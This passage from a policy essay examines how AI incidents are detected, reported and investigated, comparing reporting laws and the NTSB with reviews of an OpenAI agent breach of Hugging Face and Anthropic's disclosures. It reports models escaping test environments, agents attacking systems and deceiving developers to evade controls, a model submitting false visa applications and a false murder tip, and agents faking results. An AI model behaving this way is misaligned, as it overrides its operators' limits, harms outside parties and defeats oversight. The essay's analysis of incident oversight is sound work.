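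Companies often fail at the first step in recording an incident, which is detecting it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Detection can also require a very large search. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to find four cases in which a model under test had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

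Nobody knows how many similar events remain undetected. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened in the summer of 2026. This is an informed guess. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that companies now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, because there is too much data for people to read.

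Tracing an event to a particular system can be just as hard. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but it learned whose agent it was only after OpenAI investigated. If the model is freely downloadable, there may be no developer who can investigate. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that in June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from one device to the next. Their worm changed its strategy as it spread. If criminals released a worm like this, no AI company would have logs of its activity.

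The records that companies do keep may lead people reconstructing an incident to blame the machine. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish technical context, such as an agent's actions and permissions, from organisational context, such as who approved a change and which safeguards were in place. Software logs technical context automatically, but people have to write down organisational context. A company could therefore preserve every command an agent issued and lose the conversation in which a manager allowed the test to continue. Companies can't always keep more data, because users' conversations are private.

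Companies mostly decide what to disclose. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several events, including the visa applications and a false tip to police, but names none of the organisations affected. The company withheld the names at the organisations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have, and made its own judgment that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". These precautions are reasonable, but they mean outsiders can check little of the company's account.

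Researchers can measure the fifth filter, capture by journalists and editors, better than the others. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report every collision within ten days, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared those reports with entries in the AI Incident Database over 85 months. Companies reported between 1 and 22 collisions a month. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, and it had none in 46 of the months. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly.

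The researchers also used each series to classify every month by how serious the problem looked. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement arises because the sources cover different events. The database series seems to include Teslas under human supervision and a few crashes outside California, while the state's reports include collisions too minor for any newspaper to cover. Still, someone who relied on the database would have had almost no idea when collisions were becoming more frequent.

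News-based records best preserve deaths and spectacular failures. In the self-driving data, the peaks follow a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, a fatal Uber crash in 2018 and the Cruise crash of October 2023. Events reported in English are also more likely to be recorded. Slow, widespread harms tend to be left out, even when they affect far more people. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This did not happen on a particular day, so it is hard to record as an incident, and nobody can tell from a single conversation whether the person would have been unwell without the chatbot.

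### How reports can rise while risk falls

The number of incidents in a database depends on how much people use the technology, how often a use goes wrong and what share of failures get recorded. The invented figures below show how one of these can rise while another falls.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 400 million |
| Incidents per million uses | 2 | 1 |
| Actual incidents | 200 | 400 |
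| Share recorded | 10% | 15% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 60 |

If use of an AI system quadruples, the risk per use halves, and the share of incidents that get recorded grows by half, recorded incidents triple (4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 3). A headline reporting three times as many AI incidents would be accurate, but readers would probably conclude that the technology had become more dangerous, even though each use was half as risky. The number of people harmed would still have doubled. That total matters more to a hospital treating them than the risk per use, which matters most to someone deciding whether to use the system.

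*A pragmatic classification framework* labels this pattern "mitigating" because exposure is growing while harm per use is falling. If both were growing, the label would be "escalating" and the framework would recommend an urgent response. If the data can't support either label, the framework classes the trend as unclassifiable. That may happen often, because few companies publish how much people use their systems.

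California's self-driving programme is an exception, because companies must report their mileage. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, while the rate fell by about 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. This decline could easily be due to chance, since a trend at least this strong would appear more than a quarter of the time if the underlying rate were constant (p = 0.274). The data are weak evidence that the cars became safer, but they illustrate why incident counts need to be compared with mileage.

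Raw counts can also hide a growing risk. In the same study, recorded deepfake incidents surged in 2023, but after adjusting for media attention and the number of tools in circulation, the researchers found that the risk had already risen in March 2022. The exact date is uncertain because they estimated the number of tools from how many people had bookmarked the software on GitHub, which is a weak measure of use.

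### What companies must report

Laws could produce a more complete record than the news does, but the existing duties are narrow. The table compares them.

| | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
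| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | California's definition | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | Companies responsible for "high-risk" systems, and providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days for high-risk systems | August 2025 for general-purpose models; August 2026 for high-risk systems under the original timetable |

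California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank. The law's wording makes this unsurprising. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law sets the bar for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. A lawyer might argue that the agents' message board fits this category, but would also have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

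New York originally planned a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but it adopted the same definition, so its law would probably have missed the breach too. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. None of the three laws requires the reports to be public, so an incident could be officially recorded without reaching anyone who would retell it.

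Gomez and colleagues tested how well reporting thresholds work by applying their own eight criteria to ten documented incidents, then varying the details to see when the result would change. Five incidents met the criteria for international action and two for a lower-level alert. The clearest cases were sudden and severe, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack that used AI. The criteria worked less well for harms that built up gradually. For example, the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 nonconsensual sexual deepfakes an hour at its peak. One image might rate as moderate harm, and a rule that assesses each incident separately does not account for the combined harm.

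EU financial regulation already addresses this by making banks combine incidents that share a root cause. For harms that never stop, Gomez and colleagues propose a tolerance like the one banks use for fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and raises an alarm when losses exceed a set level. An AI company could similarly report an abnormal rise in the share of users showing signs of crisis. This would require companies to all measure the same thing, which they don't yet do.

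### The October 2026 guidance

The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October covers many events that the reporting laws leave out. It is voluntary and applies mainly to organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as a significant, uninstructed breach of the operator's explicit or implicit limits, whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A control near miss falls short of an incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies ask companies to set criteria and severity scores for both in advance, which would make it harder to redefine an embarrassing event afterwards.

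Hoefer's ten recommended practices run from preparation to public reporting. Several would strengthen the record directly, including preserving evidence, reconstructing what the agents did, finding root causes and keeping tamper-resistant logs. In one common design for such a log, each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, so anyone who changes an old entry breaks the codes that follow. This protects the record from staff who might want to make it look better, and from agents that have gained control of the computer where the log is stored.

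CyberScoop reports that the agencies also warn companies not to rely only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Much of the practical detail is still unsettled. NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026, and when it published the results in November, it still listed collecting evidence and sharing incident information as future work.

### Twenty visa applications and a false police tip

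Anthropic's October disclosures are a test case for these definitions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one of the 20 visa applications to May and the other 19 to August. The model used the real site instead of the practice form without being told to, which broke the limits of the task. The only doubt is whether the action was significant, since the State Department processed none of the applications. Twenty false submissions to a government probably count as significant, and Hoefer also thinks the case looks like a control incident.

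The police tip is harder to classify. Testers had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained none. The testers had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

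The model may therefore have broken no explicit rule. It was doing roughly what the testers had asked for, though nobody had told it to contact the police. The case counts as a control incident mainly because the definition includes implicit rules, and any operator would expect a test not to produce false evidence about a murder. Someone who thinks the testers' instructions were the real problem would want clearer ones, which the agencies also recommend.

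Anderson (2026), in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. This was a near miss in the ordinary sense but not under the guidance, which defines a control near miss as a near loss of control, because the model had already sent the form. It would have qualified if, for example, a network block had stopped the submission. The AI Incident Database could list the same event as a near harm and the OECD could list it as a hazard, while California's law would not require a report.

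The dates matter as much as the label. Hoefer notes that the case involves at least three: when the incident happened, when the company detected it and when it told those affected. The model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. The delay was 81 days, but the company knew about the tip for only the last week or two.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police had criticised the company "for taking two months to report the incident". Most of that time passed before Anthropic detected the incident, but a reader could easily think the company had kept quiet all summer. That reader would want a strict notification deadline. Even a 72-hour deadline running from detection would have shortened the delay by two weeks at most, whereas better monitoring could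 have removed most of it. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

### GovAI's recommendations

In September, before Anthropic's disclosure, GovAI had made seven recommendations for the laws in the United States and the EU:

1. Include near misses in mandatory reporting.
2. Include incidents during training, testing and a company's internal use of its models.
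3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports with trial safe harbours, which are limited protections from legal consequences.
7. Require companies to plan how they will fix failures, check that they have done so, and share the lessons across the industry.

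The first two proposals would extend the law to the Hugging Face breach, the visa applications and probably the police tip. The fourth and fifth address attribution and missing records. None of the seven headline proposals directly requires companies to search for incidents they haven't noticed, although slow detection caused most of the delay over the police tip. A heavier duty to report could even make companies less eager to look.

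The proposals are also aimed at the leading developers, whereas Matias and Zhang want independent reporting for open models and the agents that people build with them. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for agents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary ones and reports from the public. This older proposal would catch some incidents that tool developers miss, since the person an agent has harmed may be the only one who knows about the harm.

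### Candid reports as evidence in court

The main objection to better reporting, which Hoefer raises, is that plaintiffs and prosecutors can use a candid report against the company that wrote it. Companies have reason to worry, given how harshly mock jurors treated car makers that had put their risk analysis in writing. Lawyers may advise engineers to write less, and then the record will lack the facts that would correct a false story later.

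IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours that would protect companies from liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests a kind of bond for voluntary schemes, which each developer would pay before joining and get back in instalments for as long as it took part in good faith. A company that stopped reporting would lose the rest.

American aviation has had a safe harbour since the 1970s. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection doesn't extend to accidents or crimes. It works partly because the regulator wants to hear about small errors that it would otherwise never discover. AI companies have far more money at stake and more lawyers than pilots do, so the same bargain may not persuade them to be as open.

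A safe harbour that covered everything in a report could let a careless company confess early and leave its victims without the evidence they need to sue. A narrower rule could keep the report out of court while leaving the logs, emails and witnesses available. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could still try to prove that OpenAI staff let a suspicious test continue in June, but it would have to use the original documents. Legislators could also deny protection to companies that reported late, destroyed data or acted recklessly. These limits would preserve most of a victim's case but make companies somewhat less candid. The trade-off is easier for near misses, because there is usually no victim to compensate.

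### Who reads the record

A good record can correct errors about dates, instructions and numbers. It can show that Anthropic spent most of the summer unaware of the police tip, that the testers had not forbidden form submissions, and that the State Department processed none of the 20 applications. Combined with usage figures, it can also show whether a technology is becoming more dangerous or just more common. Each of these facts could change which remedy a person prefers. But the record can't correct a belief about how often agents escape if companies detect only some of the escapes, and it doesn't determine how much a society should fear them.

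Most people will also know the record only through somebody else's summary, which can introduce new errors. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post with the line "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim about fraud on an "industrial scale" to a study. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, whose contributors include McGregor, describes how an informal post came to be treated as research. A blog post based on news reports could not establish that deepfake fraud is that common, though it may well be.

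Much of an incident record's value doesn't depend on the public reading it. Flying, for example, became safer even though airline passengers don't read accident reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses such as preventing repeated failures, testing whether safety measures work and pricing insurance. Engineers, regulators and insurers can do all this even if everyone else remembers the incident wrongly.

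Legislators have staff who can look up an incident, but they also speak to voters who haven't looked it up, and a correction can go unread for years, as the one about the Pinto memo did. The legislators who cited Anthropic's blackmail test remembered that it was a test, but not that the person the model threatened was fictional. Stating that fact in the first sentence of the summary might have helped them, while a full transcript might not have.

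## Investigation bodies and the official account of an incident

Many people will read only the first sentence of an incident summary, so it matters who writes the summary. The company whose system went wrong usually writes it after an AI incident, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) writes it after an American plane crash. The NTSB also investigated the Tempe crash, and some lawyers now want to create a similar body for AI. If independent investigation can reduce distortion, as the second half of the fifth premise holds, the effect should be visible in the board's work.

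### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

Since 1975 the National Transportation Safety Board has been independent of the Department of Transportation, so it can criticise the agencies that write and enforce transport rules. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's approval, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board establishes the causes of accidents and makes recommendations, but it can't fine anyone or change a rule, and regulators may reject what it recommends.

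After a crash, the airline must preserve the wreckage and its records. Investigators go to the site, and a member of the investigating board usually tells reporters each day what they have confirmed. The board can subpoena documents and witnesses. It also invites "parties" to the inquiry, such as the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer and the pilots' union, whose technical staff help to collect the facts. Lawyers and insurers can't take part. The parties may propose conclusions, but the board's staff write the analysis. The board members then vote in public on the probable cause, any contributing factors and the recommendations.

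The party system gives a small agency access to the people who know the aircraft best, but victims may soon sue those people's employers. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, warned around 2000 that this created conflicts of interest.

Federal law bars the board's report, including the probable cause, as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Victims can still use the investigators' factual reports, so they can argue from the same measurements and interviews. This rule is close to the narrower kind of safe harbour proposed for AI incident reports. It makes candour less risky, but some risk remains because a plaintiff's lawyer who reads the report will know where to look for evidence.

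Several parts of this procedure could affect what the public remembers. Daily briefings give reporters confirmed facts while rumours are still forming. A single report, published with its evidence, gives everyone the same account to check. The probable cause is a short statement that is easy to repeat but can mislead. In the Tempe case, it listed the driver's inattention first, and many people remember little else.

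The main weakness of National Transportation Safety Board investigations is that they are slow, often taking a year or more. The board took four years to explain the crash of TWA Flight 800, and some people never accepted its explanation. In 2013 a group that included former investigators asked the board to reopen the case, and the board refused the next year.

### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 a regional jet operating for American Airlines and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The next day President Trump suggested, without evidence, that the collision was partly due to diversity hiring at the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control. That same day he ordered a review of the agency's recent hiring and safety decisions, so the government acted on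 an explanation that nobody had investigated.

The NTSB published preliminary findings within six weeks of the incident. It urged the FAA to close part of a helicopter route whenever aircraft were using a particular runway, and the FAA agreed. Investigators can therefore influence policy long before they finish an investigation.

Politicians still repeat a number from the same findings. The Senate Commerce Committee has written that the FAA failed to act on data "pointing to over 15,000 near misses" between helicopters and commercial aircraft. The board had counted 15,214 occasions, over about three years, when the two came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of those occasions, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Calling all 15,214 "near misses" overstates the danger, but the 85 very close encounters were reason enough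 on their own to review the route.

The board adopted its conclusions on 27 January 2026, almost exactly a year after the collision. It made 74 findings and 50 recommendations and published more than 19,000 pages of evidence (NTSB, 2026). It put the FAA first among the causes, for placing a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path, failing to review the route properly and relying too much on pilots to see and avoid one another. It also blamed the helicopter crew for not keeping clear of the jet, and cited an overloaded control tower and failings in the Army, but it did not list diversity hiring among the causes.

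### How the findings affected the bill

Congress argued mostly about ADS-B In, equipment that receives position broadcasts from other aircraft and can warn pilots of nearby traffic. Aircraft in most controlled American airspace must already broadcast their position through ADS-B Out, but the FAA doesn't require ADS-B In. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026) notes that the National Transportation Safety Board has recommended requiring it since 2008.

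The board simulated the equipment and found that the jet's crew would have heard warnings 59 and 35 seconds before the collision. It concluded that this would have given both crews more time and helped them locate each other. But investigators also simplify, especially when they are trying to persuade a legislature. The board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, went further than its conclusion at a Senate hearing in February. Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026) reports her saying that the accident would not have happened if a bill then stalled in the House had been law. That may be true, but a simulation of alerts can't establish what the pilots would have done.

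The stalled bill was the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In. The Senate had passed it unanimously in December 2025, a month before the board adopted its findings. In late February 2026 it fell one vote short in the House, where it was considered under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. House committee leaders had meanwhile introduced their own bill, the ALERT Act, which they said addressed all 50 of the board's recommendations (House Armed Services Committee, *Aviation Safety Bill to Address Factors in DCA Crash*, 2026).

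The board disagreed, and on 26 February its members and senior staff wrote to the House leaders that they could not support the bill "in its current form" (Homendy, Graham and colleagues, 2026). They thought it would carry out only a few of the recommendations and objected that it did not require ADS-B In wherever ADS-B Out is compulsory. The board also published a side-by-side comparison of the bill and its own recommendations. According to TTNews' *NTSB's Homendy*, the chairwoman called the House members' claim misleading.

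House leaders published a revised text on 24 March. The NTSB responded the next day in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026). It said the actions the revised text required would address the recommendations once completed, and thanked the House leaders for accepting its technical advice. The House passed the revised bill in April.

The two chambers then spent months reconciling their versions. In mid-November they agreed in principle on the civilian provisions, but *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported that they were still negotiating over military aircraft. They announced a final agreement on 7 December. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that both chambers expected to consider it as part of a larger year-end package, so it was not yet law.

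The agreed text would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031, almost seven years after the collision. It would also order a national review of helicopter routes and an expert panel on how the FAA manages safety. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) reports that routine military flights could no longer use an exemption that lets them fly without broadcasting their position. Each of these provisions addresses a problem that investigators documented, so the bill is a poor example of a remedy that doesn't match the problem.

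The board deserves some of the credit, but victims' families and pilots also pressed Congress, and the House bill competed with a strong Senate bill. The main remedy was already 18 years old in 2026, and senators had voted for it before the final report came out. The report therefore helped more by stopping the House from weakening the remedy than by supplying it. This was possible because the recommendations were numbered and public, so anyone could check the claim that a bill addressed them all.

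Congress acted on TWA Flight 800 before the same board had found the cause, but the contrast with 2025 doesn't prove that investigators have become more influential. In 1996 the cause of the explosion was a mystery, whereas in 2025 it was clear from the first night that two aircraft had collided, which left less room for rumour. The debate in Congress also can't show what the public remembers. Surveying people on why the aircraft collided and what would have prevented it would be a better test.

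### Two weaker boards

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates industrial chemical accidents. Congress created it in 1990 and modeled it on the NTSB, and it began work in 1998. It can subpoena evidence but has about a tenth of the NTSB's budget.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) can change the account of an accident. After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company's first report concentrated on mistakes by operators and their supervisors. Two years later, the CSB also traced the disaster to cost-cutting and poor oversight by BP's senior management. The board makes animated films of accidents as well, which have drawn millions of views online. Few people will read a report on a refinery, but a film can show them its findings with images that match the record, unlike the photograph of an earlier fire that was used to depict the 1969 Cuyahoga River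 fire.

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) is weakest when others control the evidence. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig exploded in 2010, the rig's owner, Transocean, resisted the board's subpoenas, and an appeals court did not settle the dispute until 2014. The board published its final volumes in 2016, long after the public had formed its view of the spill. When a fertiliser store exploded in West, Texas, in 2013, federal criminal investigators took control of the site. The CSB complained that they kept its staff out for weeks and altered the evidence. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed closing the board.

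The Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022 within the Department of Homeland Security, was even weaker. It had no subpoena power, and its members were officials and executives from technology companies, some of which competed with the companies under review. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021 after Russian hackers broke into federal agencies through SolarWinds software, but the board never reviewed that attack.

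The US Cyber Safety Review Board forced one important correction. In September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation of how Chinese hackers had obtained a key that let them read US officials' email. By November, the company had admitted to the board that the explanation was inaccurate. It left the public statement uncorrected until March 2024, six months after publishing it, when the board had repeatedly asked about a correction. The board then published a report that called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

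In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were reviewing Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. An executive order had created the board, so closing it required no vote in Congress.

### The outside review of the OpenAI breach

The review of the Hugging Face breach by METR and Redwood Research was the nearest equivalent to an NTSB plane crash investigation, as no government board conducted one. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

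Wijk and colleagues describe the terms in detail. OpenAI set the dates under review, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' first message boards in May and their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones that METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the test had contributed. Several matters lay outside the review:

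- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- how it had arisen in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the agents had compromised other systems
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate

The investigators interviewed nine researchers in some depth and could ask for data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the prototype that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, mostly to have an OpenAI model analyse the transcripts. Other copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

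OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. The investigators could say publicly if they thought a cut had hidden something important, and they reported no such cut beyond those marked in the text.

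OpenAI planned only one two-day visit for the investigators and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators noted gaps, the company invited them back twice and eventually gave them about 1,000 more transcripts. The investigators substantially revised their report after each return visit. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but the accuracy of the public account depended on its willingness to keep helping.

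Wijk and colleagues also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about wording and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators who can compel evidence have less reason to worry about this because they depend less on being invited.

The table compares this arrangement with the three boards.

| | Could it compel evidence? | Who set the scope? | Who decided what to publish? |
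|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Yes | The board, within its legal duties | The board |
| Chemical Safety Board | Yes, but companies have resisted | The board | The board |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | No | The administration | The Department of Homeland Security |
| METR and Redwood review | No | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed on the questions | The investigators, subject to OpenAI's redactions |

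Lawmakers were less satisfied than the investigators. In a letter of 2 September, published by his office, Rep. Greg Casar wrote that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release". He criticised the narrow range of dates and listed questions that OpenAI had not answered, including whether anyone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. Blumenthal accused the company of "taking steps to limit independent accountability" and asked whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see.

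The complaints about scope are fair, since the investigators listed the same limits themselves. Calling the investigators "hand-picked" is accurate in that OpenAI could have refused them, but it may wrongly suggest that they were compliant. They corrected OpenAI's explanation of why the agents had attacked, which is good evidence that they were independent within the limits they had accepted.

### Proposals for an AI investigator

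*'Urgency Is Real'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body, modeled on the NTSB, that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. To protect companies, they suggest clear triggers for opening an investigation, legal protection for some confidential information, and priority for a single agency so that a developer doesn't face several inquiries at once.

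Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a similar bill in September. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a board of five members who would serve five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses, would not assign legal fault and would work separately from regulators. It would also examine near misses and gaps in federal oversight.

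The proposed board would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face would fall within that scope if a platform for sharing AI models counts as critical infrastructure. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal would be harder to include because the portal belongs to a foreign government. Yet that case shows why a dated, independent account would be useful. Johnson reports that the breach happened in June, that OpenAI learned of it in August and that, according to the Australian prime minister, the company notified the government on 10 September through a general email inbox. The delay therefore came from both late detection and late notification.

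In November, members of both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The bill followed a series of technology outages and includes safeguards for AI agents that the government uses. Support from both parties gives it a political advantage over Markey's bill, and a board created by statute would be harder to abolish than the one dismissed in 2025. To avoid that board's other weaknesses, the new board would need the power to compel evidence from unwilling companies.

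Congress could also investigate on its own. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice plan, urges the government to evaluate systemic failures with a view to regulation. Committees already have subpoena power, and IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that Senator Hawley opened the subcommittee investigation of OpenAI with 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October. A committee can start at once, but its members also want to win elections and promote their own bills, and the next election may replace its chairman. A committee is better suited to getting documents released than to writing an account that both parties will accept.

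*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a national commission that would issue an initial report within six months. Its members would include congressional leaders, former officials, independent experts and AI developers. It would consider the government's role, companies' duties, information sharing and international agreements, including with China. The commission would address future policy rather than explain a particular incident, so it could not replace an investigator. It could use an investigator's findings, though, and its mixed membership would be less of a problem if somebody else had established the facts.

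None of these designs guarantees independence from the president. The White House dismissed the NTSB's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, during the Washington investigation. The board still published findings that blamed a federal agency, but a new AI board would have less of a reputation to protect it. Fixed terms and public votes would at least make interference easier to notice.

### When the official account misleads

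Scholars who study inquiries doubt that inquiry reports are a neutral alternative to public memory. In a 2004 article on the official report into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, Andrew Brown, a British scholar of organisations, argued that the report's writers turned conflicting testimony into one authoritative story. Brown also argued that such reports calm the public by suggesting that experts understand a disaster and can prevent the next one. Inquiry reports have the narrative form that Schudson described, with the added authority of a judge or a government seal.

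This is a good reason to read reports critically, but it doesn't show that they get causes wrong. The Piper Alpha inquiry led to a new system of offshore regulation that addressed failures the inquiry had documented. Investigators also have to select evidence, because nobody can act on a full transcript of testimony. The best safeguard is to publish the evidence and any dissent with the report, as the NTSB does, so that readers can see what was left out.

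Nuclear regulators rely on calculations that a serious accident is extremely unlikely. In *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), John Downer, who studies how experts assess the safety of complex technologies, argues that officials and experts protected those calculations after Fukushima by treating the accident as an exception. They said that the plant was old, that its operator had broken the rules, that other countries were different or that engineers had since fixed the problem. In an English introduction, the chairman of the Japanese parliament's inquiry called the disaster "Made in Japan" and traced it to the country's culture. The inquiry harshly criticized the operator and its regulator, but a foreign reader could conclude from the introduction that reactors elsewhere were safe.

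Such explanations are sometimes correct, since some plants really are worse than others. Investigators can test them by looking for similar events elsewhere. OpenAI called the combination of causes behind the Hugging Face breach "rare and unexpected", but the METR and Redwood review did not cover whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. There was already reason to look for one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping test environments or faking results.

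Arnold and Llerena would keep each investigation "bound to the incident". This would protect companies from open-ended searches but could stop an investigator from checking whether the incident was exceptional. Markey's board would be better placed to check this because it could look at near misses and systemic weaknesses. An AI investigator could also be allowed to conduct separate safety studies, as the NTSB is, which would keep individual inquiries short.

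### Evidence and timing

An AI investigator would depend on the developer more than the NTSB depends on an airline. After a plane crash, the NTSB can examine the wreckage and the FAA's radar data. After the Hugging Face breach, the victim's logs showed what the agents had done, but OpenAI held the agents' reasoning, their instructions and the models. METR says outside investigators need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. In its most demanding tests, researchers would remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed.

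A subpoena can't recover something that nobody recorded, so an investigator would also need a rule like the one on wreckage, requiring companies to preserve logs and models after an incident. AI evidence could be better than wreckage in one respect, because investigators can run a preserved model many times under different conditions but can't rerun an aircraft crash. They would need funding for this work. If six days of analysis costs $400,000, the Chemical Safety Board's yearly budget of roughly $14 million would pay for about 35 such reviews and leave nothing for salaries.

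Developers could object that compulsory inquiries would expose trade secrets and make staff less open. The NTSB already handles aircraft makers' confidential designs, and an AI body could work under similar rules. The loss of openness is a more serious problem, since OpenAI's researchers spoke freely to guests the company had invited and might have said less with a lawyer present. Keeping investigators' conclusions out of lawsuits for damages would help, and a company could still volunteer more than a subpoena required.

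Even a powerful investigator may report after the law has passed, though lawmakers can return to the subject. The 9/11 Commission published its report almost three years after Congress passed the Patriot Act. Five months later, in December 2004, Congress passed a second law that reorganised the intelligence agencies along the lines the commission had proposed.

METR expects a full inquiry into an AI incident to take weeks or months and thinks narrower inquiries could give the public basic facts sooner. Its review with Redwood appeared 36 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach. The Kill Switch Act, introduced about five weeks before the review appeared, was still in committee, so its sponsors had time to reconsider the exclusion for structured testing. House leaders had revised the ALERT Act within a month of the NTSB's objection. But the NTSB had given them 50 recommendations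 to compare with their bill, whereas the terms of the OpenAI review did not cover remedies.
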